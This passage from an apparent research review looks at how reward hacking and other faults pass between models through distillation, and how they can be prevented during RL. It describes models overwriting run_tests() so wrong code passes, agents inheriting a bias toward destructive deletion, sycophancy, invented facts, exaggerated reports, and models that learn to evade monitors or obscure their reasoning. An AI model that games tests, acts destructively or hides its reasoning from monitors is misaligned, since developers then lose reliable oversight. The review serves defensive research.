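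The students' rate also depended on the system prompt. It was 50.4% with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without one, which is close to the original rate. A developer should therefore test a student both with the prompt used in retraining and with the prompts real users will send, since either test alone could miss an inherited fault.

Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights. Their teachers had acquired the preference by fine-tuning, not from a prompt, which may explain the different result. However, the models also differed greatly in size, and the Pythia models had no training as assistants.

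### Changing the base model

If a shared starting point makes transfer more likely, a developer could reduce it by training a different model on the filtered outputs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains why this should work. When a teacher generates unrelated data, it acts much like a random network and turns its bias into small shifts in its output. A student can recover the bias from those shifts only if it has the same internal structure. For example, Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting data had no effect on a Nemotron model, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

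Tang and colleagues showed that the protection is incomplete. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Model family | What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median effect in successful runs (percentage points) |
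|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Initial weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Pretraining text only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

These effects are larger than chance in every row, so transfer doesn't require a shared initialisation in the table's sense, which is the random weights before pretraining. In the theorem, "initialisation" means the weights from which the teacher and student both begin their later training. The rows where both start from the same pretrained model meet the theorem's condition, and transfer was by far the strongest there. An RL-trained model and its starting checkpoint also meet that condition.

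Switching to another base model therefore looks useful but not sufficient, at least for training on text. When Tang and colleagues instead had students write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities, teacher-student pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. This was partly because the probabilities still covered the animals' names, even though the text did not mention them. Removing 43 tokens, different spellings of ten animals' names, from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer.

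Tang and colleagues also found out what carried the preference in the number sequences. They counted how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These random sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A number that is slightly more common than usual doesn't look suspicious in any single example, so a developer would have to compare the whole data set with one from a harmless teacher to find such a signal.

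### Agents that delete too much

Dang and colleagues looked for subliminal learning in agents, where the fault to be passed on is an action. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, and the resulting teacher model became too ready to delete. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a destructive word or tool name and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

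The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action. Averaged over three training runs, its first choice was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rates for the individual runs were 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

Some of this was a general effect of the training. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks also made destructive first choices in 16.4% of trials, apparently because the short plans in the data taught it to act without investigating. The researchers therefore built a version in which the tools really ran and the agent could investigate first. In that version, the harmless teacher's student stayed close to the original model. The biased student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original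 model and 11.2% for a control whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible actions.

Filtering with a language-model auditor did not stop the students from acquiring the bias. Dang and colleagues checked that Qwen2.5-14B could recognise eight known cases, then prompted it to flag any plan that even hinted at destruction. This removed only one of 1,200 plans, which called purge_records. The average rate of destructive choices rose from 35.5% to 41.8%. The whole increase came from the single run that had lost the plan, where the rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Such a large change after removing one example shows how much chance affects these runs, so the increase is not evidence that the auditor made matters worse.

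The filter may have transmitted part of the bias. The keyword filter discarded 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans, but at most three of the 400 from either control teacher. It also removed every plan for some prompts, leaving between 22 and 52 of the 60 prompts, so which prompts remained gave information about the teacher's bias. An auditor that reads one plan at a time can approve every plan and still miss this pattern. In larger models the filter kept most of the data and the bias transferred anyway, so selection can't be the whole explanation. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the bias.

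This is a good reason to use the same prompts for every student in a comparison. If a habit filter removes all the answers to some prompts, the developer can draw more samples for those prompts, as with hard problems, or drop them from the control student's data as well.

### Faults that depend on a trigger

A reward hack usually appears only when the model sees an opportunity, so it matters whether a conditional trait can transfer. Dang and colleagues trained teachers to act destructively only after a certain phrase, and their students did not inherit this behavior. But the teachers had learned the rule poorly, choosing a destructive action in an average of 39% of trials with the phrase and 8% without it.

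Dubiński and colleagues used stronger teachers, which answered in French 95.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name and never otherwise. Students that learned from the teachers' probabilities on number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none of the others. When students learned from the text alone, the behaviour appeared only after about 3.4 million sequences, and its rate reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training. The agents had trained on at most a few hundred plans, so their failure to learn the trigger is weak evidence of what would happen with a much larger data set, such as the roughly 4.3 billion tokens in DeepSeek-AI's second retraining.

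### Starting again from random weights

The most thorough protection is a student that shares no weights with the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied this for unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a finished model. Ordinary unlearning tends to hide the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove, and trained an ideal model that never saw Korean. After they taught the bilingual model to copy the ideal model's outputs, the two behaved almost identically. Yet the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster when trained on Korean text again. A student with random initial weights, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model. Later experiments used a different teacher, a model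 in which ordinary unlearning had suppressed the unwanted ability, and the student with random initial weights was again much slower to relearn it.

Retraining the RL-trained model on its own clean outputs may stop it from reward hacking but leave the ability to hack in its weights, where a later round of training could revive it. Training the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning on those outputs instead avoids this problem, unless that checkpoint could already hack. To test whether the ability remains, a developer can fine-tune both the retrained RL model and the original starting checkpoint on a few examples of the hack. If the retrained model learns the hack much faster, the retraining hid the ability without removing it.

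A fresh student is expensive, because it has to learn everything else again too. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the suppressed model's weights instead of discarding them:

W_student = (1 − α)W_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. The researchers then trained the damaged model to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. A larger α made the removed ability harder to relearn but required more training. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. That is still far more compute than a developer normally uses for filtered retraining.

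The method also reduced the model's ability somewhat in a more realistic test. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers think it needed more training, because they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

These results are consistent with the evidence for subliminal learning, because Lee and colleagues' teacher had already stopped showing the unwanted ability before it was used to train a student. In filtered retraining, the teacher still has the full fault, and the filter only removes visible signs of it from the training data. To get the same protection, a developer would first have to suppress the fault in the RL-trained model and then train a fresh student on its outputs.

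### From these teachers to RL-trained ones

None of these experiments tested subliminal transfer from a teacher whose weights had acquired the trait through reinforcement learning:

| Experiment | How the teacher acquired its trait | What happened to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Love of owls | System prompt | Inherited it from the same base model |
| Hacking by GPT-4o-mini | System prompt | Hacked more, at least partly because of visible reasoning |
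| Love of wolves | System prompt | Inherited it with some adapters, not with full fine-tuning |
| Animal preferences in Pythia and OLMo | Fine-tuning | Inherited them, most strongly from the same model |
| Destructive agents | Fine-tuning on 150 examples | Inherited the bias, but not a weakly learned trigger |
| Letter counting and French answers | Fine-tuning | Inherited part of each |
| Cheating at chess | Steering vector optimised for reward | Attempted hacks in 58.3% of games |
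| Digit recognition | Supervised training | Learned most of it from meaningless outputs |
| Korean | Pretraining, then suppression | A fresh student did not inherit it |

The chess experiment comes closest, because a reward shaped the teacher's behaviour. But the reward adjusted only a single vector added at one layer, and the weights did not change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which used prompted teachers, argues that students generally learn such a vector in subliminal learning. If so, traits that a single vector can produce should transfer most easily. Dubiński and colleagues found that a vector could reproduce only a narrower version of the skills their students had acquired, so learning a vector is probably not the only mechanism.

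Transfer from RL-trained teachers is plausible too. The rank-1 experiments of Cai, Cao and colleagues showed that the strongest component of an RL update can carry most of its effect, which makes the update somewhat like a steering vector. The student also trains on a lot of data from the tasks where the teacher learned its habits. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that this overlap could strengthen transfer, but they did not test it. However, RL often changes the outputs only a little, which leaves a weaker signal, and a rare habit contributes very little to that signal.

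The experiment would be fairly simple. The UK AI Security Institute trained models with hackable tests and repeated the training with the hacks disabled. A developer could have both kinds of model answer questions unrelated to programming, train one copy of the starting checkpoint on each set of answers, and compare how often the two copies hack. Both teachers went through reinforcement learning, so any difference between the students would come from the hacking and not from reinforcement learning in general. A third student, built on an unrelated base model, would help show whether the answers contained visible traces of the fault.

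*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a hidden trait can also pass to a student trained with reinforcement learning. The student learned with GRPO from its own outputs, which were scored by a language model with the trait, and the trait reached the student through the scores alone. If a developer follows filtered retraining with more reinforcement learning and uses the faulty model as the judge, the fault might return through the scores.

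### Repeated correction

Each round of filtering and retraining removes only the faults that the detector can find. If one round leaves some of a fault behind and a developer repeats the process until the tests find nothing, any faults the detector misses will remain.

Suppose a model exaggerates its results in 10% of its reports. In 8% the exaggeration is crude, and the detector catches nine out of ten of these. In the other 2% it is subtle, and the detector never catches it. If each student copies the rates in its training data, the rates change as follows:

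| Rounds of correction | Crude exaggeration | Subtle exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.86% | 2.16% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 2.17% |
| 3 | 0.009% | 2.17% |

After three rounds, the detector flags fewer than one report in 10,000, but the model still exaggerates in more than one in 50. Subtle exaggerations have become slightly more common because the filter discarded other outputs. If the developer also trains several students and keeps the one that scores best on the detector, this selection favours students whose faults are hard to detect.

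This calculation assumes that the crude and subtle forms are independent. They may instead share a cause, such as a general tendency to please the reader, in which case training on honest reports might weaken both. To find out, the developer needs a test that was not used to filter or to choose between students. For exaggerated reports, this could be a set of tasks checked by hand and used only once, at the end. If the filter's detector shows a large improvement but the reserved test shows a small one, further rounds with the same detector will mostly make the remaining faults harder to see.

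## Limiting side effects during reinforcement learning

Filtering and retraining start with a model that already has the fault. A developer with the resources for another run of reinforcement learning can instead try to prevent the fault by limiting how much training changes the model or by changing what it rewards.

### The KL penalty

The usual way to limit movement is a KL penalty. Training then maximises

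average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually the starting checkpoint. The coefficient β sets the price of movement. If β is 0.1, each extra unit of KL divergence has to bring at least 0.1 in average reward to be worthwhile. A large β keeps the model close to the reference at the expense of reward, and a small β does the opposite. The divergence is an average over answers that the new model writes, so it grows fastest when the model often writes things that the reference almost never would. Stray foreign words and newly discovered exploits both fit that description.

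β need not be fixed. In the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models, according to Lambert, the researchers chose a target for the KL divergence. Their software raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at about the same divergence, which would also make their side effects easier to compare. Lambert's own group measured the trade-off while training agents to work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

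The penalty applies to all movement, whether useful or harmful. Suppose the starting checkpoint solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and hacks its tests once in 1,000 attempts. Both answers earn a reward of 3, and wrong answers earn nothing. The ideal model under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, which gives:

| β | Correct answers | Hacks | Wrong answers |
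|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 55.3% |
| 0.3 | 48.9% | 48.9% | 2.2% |

No value of β favours the correct answer over the hack, but the penalty protects better on easier problems. If the checkpoint solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time, correct answers remain 200 times as common as hacks in the ideal model. But in real training all problems share the same weights, so a hack learned on hard problems can spread to easy ones.

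Rare habits, such as occasionally misreporting work, add little to KL divergence, so a β high enough to prevent one would also suppress much harmless or useful change. The KL penalty is better suited to preventing forgetting, which rises with KL divergence. Training only a low-rank adapter also restricts changes to the weights, whether or not they are useful.

Some researchers have tried more selective limits. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a different way of keeping a model near its reference works better than the penalties in common use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a KL penalty on the prompt alone. A language model computes probabilities for the tokens in both the prompt and its answer, and this penalty keeps only the prompt probabilities close to the reference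 model's. This is meant to preserve how the model represents the task while leaving it free to find better answers. On three tasks, hack rates stayed under 3%, compared with up to 100% in standard training. If this result holds for other models, it is good evidence that where a penalty applies matters more than its overall strength.

### Readability under three training pressures

In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, student researchers varied the KL coefficient, length budget and sampling temperature, using two small models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They had another model, Grok 4 Fast, rate the readability of each chain of thought from 0 to 100, based on use of English, grammar, word choice, ease of understanding and suitable length. Because this single score combines several qualities, a wordy chain of thought in perfect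 English could score the same as a concise one with a few foreign words.

The KL coefficients were ±0.001, ±0.01, ±0.05 and ±0.1. A negative coefficient rewards the model for moving away from the reference model. The students wanted to see whether this would produce reasoning that was unreadable but still useful. Instead, the models often solved the problem in plain English and then added long strings of junk. One answer ended with the same punctuation repeated hundreds of times. The junk increased the divergence without disturbing the reasoning that earned the reward. At a low sampling temperature of 0.3, the output of models with negative coefficients often stayed fully readable even after two passes through the training problems.

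These results are better evidence about rewarding divergence than about penalising it. The students compared coefficients by accuracy on school arithmetic and by how well a model could avoid the word "determine" when told to, which they used as a measure of its control over its reasoning. Adding the KL term to the reward as well as the training loss gave slightly higher accuracy and less control. Neither measure shows whether a positive coefficient prevents strange text.

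Temperature had a clearer effect. The students trained the smaller model on about 64,000 problems at a temperature of 1.5, with no bonus for variety. The model eventually wrote some nonsense words even when they sampled from it at a temperature of 1, although it still answered correctly. A moderate training temperature is therefore a simple precaution, but a lower temperature also makes it harder for the model to discover rare solutions.

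The length experiments gave a reward for a correct answer and subtracted an amount proportional to the distance from a token budget:

reward = correct − α × |budget − length|

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and α sets the strength of the length penalty. The students expected tight budgets to produce compressed, unreadable reasoning, but accuracy fell first. In a short run on 8,000 problems, with a budget of 10 tokens, the larger model used about 270 and got 86.5% of the answers right, compared with 88.8% with a budget of 500. In a longer run with a budget of 50 on every problem, it learned to use almost exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. In another run, the students gradually lowered the budget and allowed some leeway around it. Answers shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text remained generally readable.

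One reader described a different outcome, but had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote. The reader was training Qwen3-4B on questions from prediction markets, and its reasoning kept getting shorter. To prevent this, the reader penalised answers outside a window of 800 to 1,200 tokens, and the language became garbled. A window of 200 to 1,000 tokens gave normal text, and a target of about 1,600 tokens gave complete gibberish. Perhaps the model had nothing useful to add and filled the space with whatever did no harm. The setting that gave normal text had both a wider window and a lower target, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

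### A benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compares several ways to prevent one hack. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, to solve programming problems. Each prompt mentioned that the function run_tests() would check the solution. If the model wrote its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one, and a wrong program could pass. Passing earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5.

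The original model overwrote the tests in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of training with the loophole open, it hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% it overwrote the tests but also solved the problem. After the same training with the loophole closed, it hacked about 0% of the time. This second run is the standard for judging a remedy, because it shows what the model can learn when hacking is impossible.

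Most of the remedies relied on a monitor that flags suspected hacks. With a penalty, a flagged answer loses 3 points. With screening, the software drops the answer so that it has no direct effect on the weights. The researchers tried perfect labels, labels with deliberate random errors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals) and another language model as a judge. They trained three times with each method:

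| Method | Reward hacking after training | Programming accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, perfect labels | About 0% | Higher than with the loophole closed |
| Screening, perfect labels | 0.9% | Higher than with the loophole closed |
| Penalty, 90% accurate labels | 15% on average, from one failed run | Lower than with perfect labels |
| Penalty, probe | 0% | Higher than with the judge |
| Screening, probe | One run of three failed | Higher than with the judge |
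| Penalty, judge | Largely suppressed | Well below perfect labels and the probe |
| Screening, judge | Two runs of three failed | Well below perfect labels and the probe |
| Inoculation prompting | From low to almost complete | Lowest with the prompt that protected best |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the accuracy gain did not require this hack. The researchers could not explain why accuracy ended up higher than with the loophole closed.

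An imperfect monitor can fail because hacking still earns more than trying. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, and let s be the chance that an honest attempt is correct. The average rewards are

hack: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3s

Hacking earns a higher average reward than an honest attempt whenever s is below 0.2, and the model initially solved only about 20% of the training problems. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1, below that of an honest attempt with no chance of success. But it would also increase the penalty for honest answers that the monitor flagged by mistake, and GRPO would spread that penalty over every token, including good code.

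Inoculation prompting tells the model about the loophole during training, or asks it to pass the tests by any means, so that hacking becomes a response to the instruction. The developer then removes the instruction. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports much better results with this method than *Steering RL Training* does. Two Qwen models hacked nearly 100% of the time in training and almost never once the instruction was gone. But a low hack rate alone is not enough for a developer who wants to keep an accuracy gain, because a model that hacks every problem gets its reward without solving any, and that reward does little to make it more accurate.

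### More runs and weaker results

Readers who tried to repeat the benchmark had mixed success. One reported that it worked, but had sped up the experiment by taking some early answers from a model that already hacked. Another found the data sets missing from the public code and, after the researchers restored them, saw almost no hacking in a run without any remedy. The public discussion doesn't give the cause. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. So a developer who sees no hacking in one run with a remedy can't conclude that the remedy worked.

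Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained for twice as many steps and used ten random seeds instead of three. The model hacked in all ten runs without a remedy, despite a KL penalty with a β of 0.001. At that β, a divergence of 100 would subtract only 0.1 from the reward, while passing the tests adds 3. With easier problems, the model hacked in six of ten runs. This fits the calculation above, since honest attempts receive more reward on problems that the model can solve.

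Screening with perfect labels failed in four of the ten runs. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and was wrong. Correct answers that overwrote the tests stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so the model kept learning to overwrite the tests. This problem would have been easy to miss in three runs, because a method that fails 40% of the time has a 22% chance of succeeding in all three. The same mistake is possible in filtered retraining, where a developer should drop every answer that tampers with the tests, even if the answer is correct.

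The probe also did worse than the one in the earlier work. It was trained on general examples of deception, and models still hacked in most runs that used it as a penalty. A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs suppressed the behaviour, but the hacking had to happen in those runs first. Wong and colleagues also found that models can learn to evade monitors that looked accurate before training.

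Wong and colleagues then combined a more sensitive monitor, easier problems and a more capable judge model, and tried this in two other settings. In the first, a medical chatbot earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved judge cut this sycophancy by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the partial credit, with no loss of performance. In the second, a model wrote short biographies and earned double credit for detail, which led it to invent facts. The improved judge cut the rate of this hacking by 86.2 points, but the model's accuracy improved less. The share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 23% before training to 32%, compared with 49% under ordinary weighting of the rewards, so the model kept about 35% of the improvement. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance,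 although their medical result comes close.

### Rewarding readable reasoning

These experiments used models that answered without a chain of thought. For models that use one, a developer could also reward keeping it readable, so that people can check the reasoning for mistakes and signs of hacking. The drawback may be small, since DeepSeek-AI's language-consistency reward kept language mixing from increasing and only slightly reduced accuracy in programming.

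A reward for readable text does not require the text to reflect how the model reached its answer. In the run with a budget of 50 tokens, for example, the model was asked how many metres ahead a runner finished. It wrote that the runners' speeds and the difference in their times were known, and that the result was 14 metres. Every sentence was in plain English, but the text contained no calculation and the answer was wrong. A judge of readability could rate this above correct reasoning that contains a few foreign words.

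A reward for readability could make explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer more common. If the reward for the answer doesn't depend on the explanation, the easiest way for the model to improve its score is to add a tidy one, and the reasoning behind the answer may happen inside the network without appearing in the text. The legibility researchers cite an earlier attempt in which models easily exploited readability monitors. Penalising suspicious content carries a related risk. Wong and colleagues cite work in which penalising reward hacking visible in the chain of thought failed to stop the hacking and led models to obscure their reasoning.

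A narrow rule is safer than a general judge because a model has fewer ways to satisfy it without doing what the developer wants. DeepSeek-AI's reward counted words in the target language, but a model can still raise its score by adding words in that language without removing any foreign ones. A developer can check whether the readable text still affects the answer by changing a number in the middle of the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the answer changes less often than in a model trained without the readability reward, the text has probably become less faithful.

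A reader of the legibility experiments suggested having a much weaker model paraphrase the reasoning during training. The model being trained would then have to rely on meanings that survive rewording, and strange tokens would lose any private meaning. This wouldn't guarantee honest reasoning. A poor paraphrase could also remove a necessary step, so the developer would need to compare accuracy with that of a run without paraphrasing.

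### Prevention or repair

Prevention makes most sense when the developer already knows the side effect and can describe it precisely. If a run never rewards a hack, the developer doesn't have to remove it from the weights later, and distillation can't pass it on to another model. But prevention requires a new run of reinforcement learning, probably several, because results vary so much between seeds. General precautions such as a KL penalty or a lower temperature don't require the developer to know the fault in advance, but they also restrict useful changes.

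Repair can start from a finished model, after people have used it and found unexpected faults. It also tends to take less compute, but the new model can inherit whatever the filter fails to detect.

An imperfect detector can do more harm during reinforcement learning than in a single round of filtering. In filtered retraining, the teacher is fixed, so missed faults stay about as common as in its outputs. In reinforcement learning, each missed hack earns full reward and becomes more likely in the next batch. A developer with a weak detector may therefore do better to repair the model first. The faulty outputs found along the way can help train a more specific detector for the next run, as the three failed runs did for Wong and colleagues.
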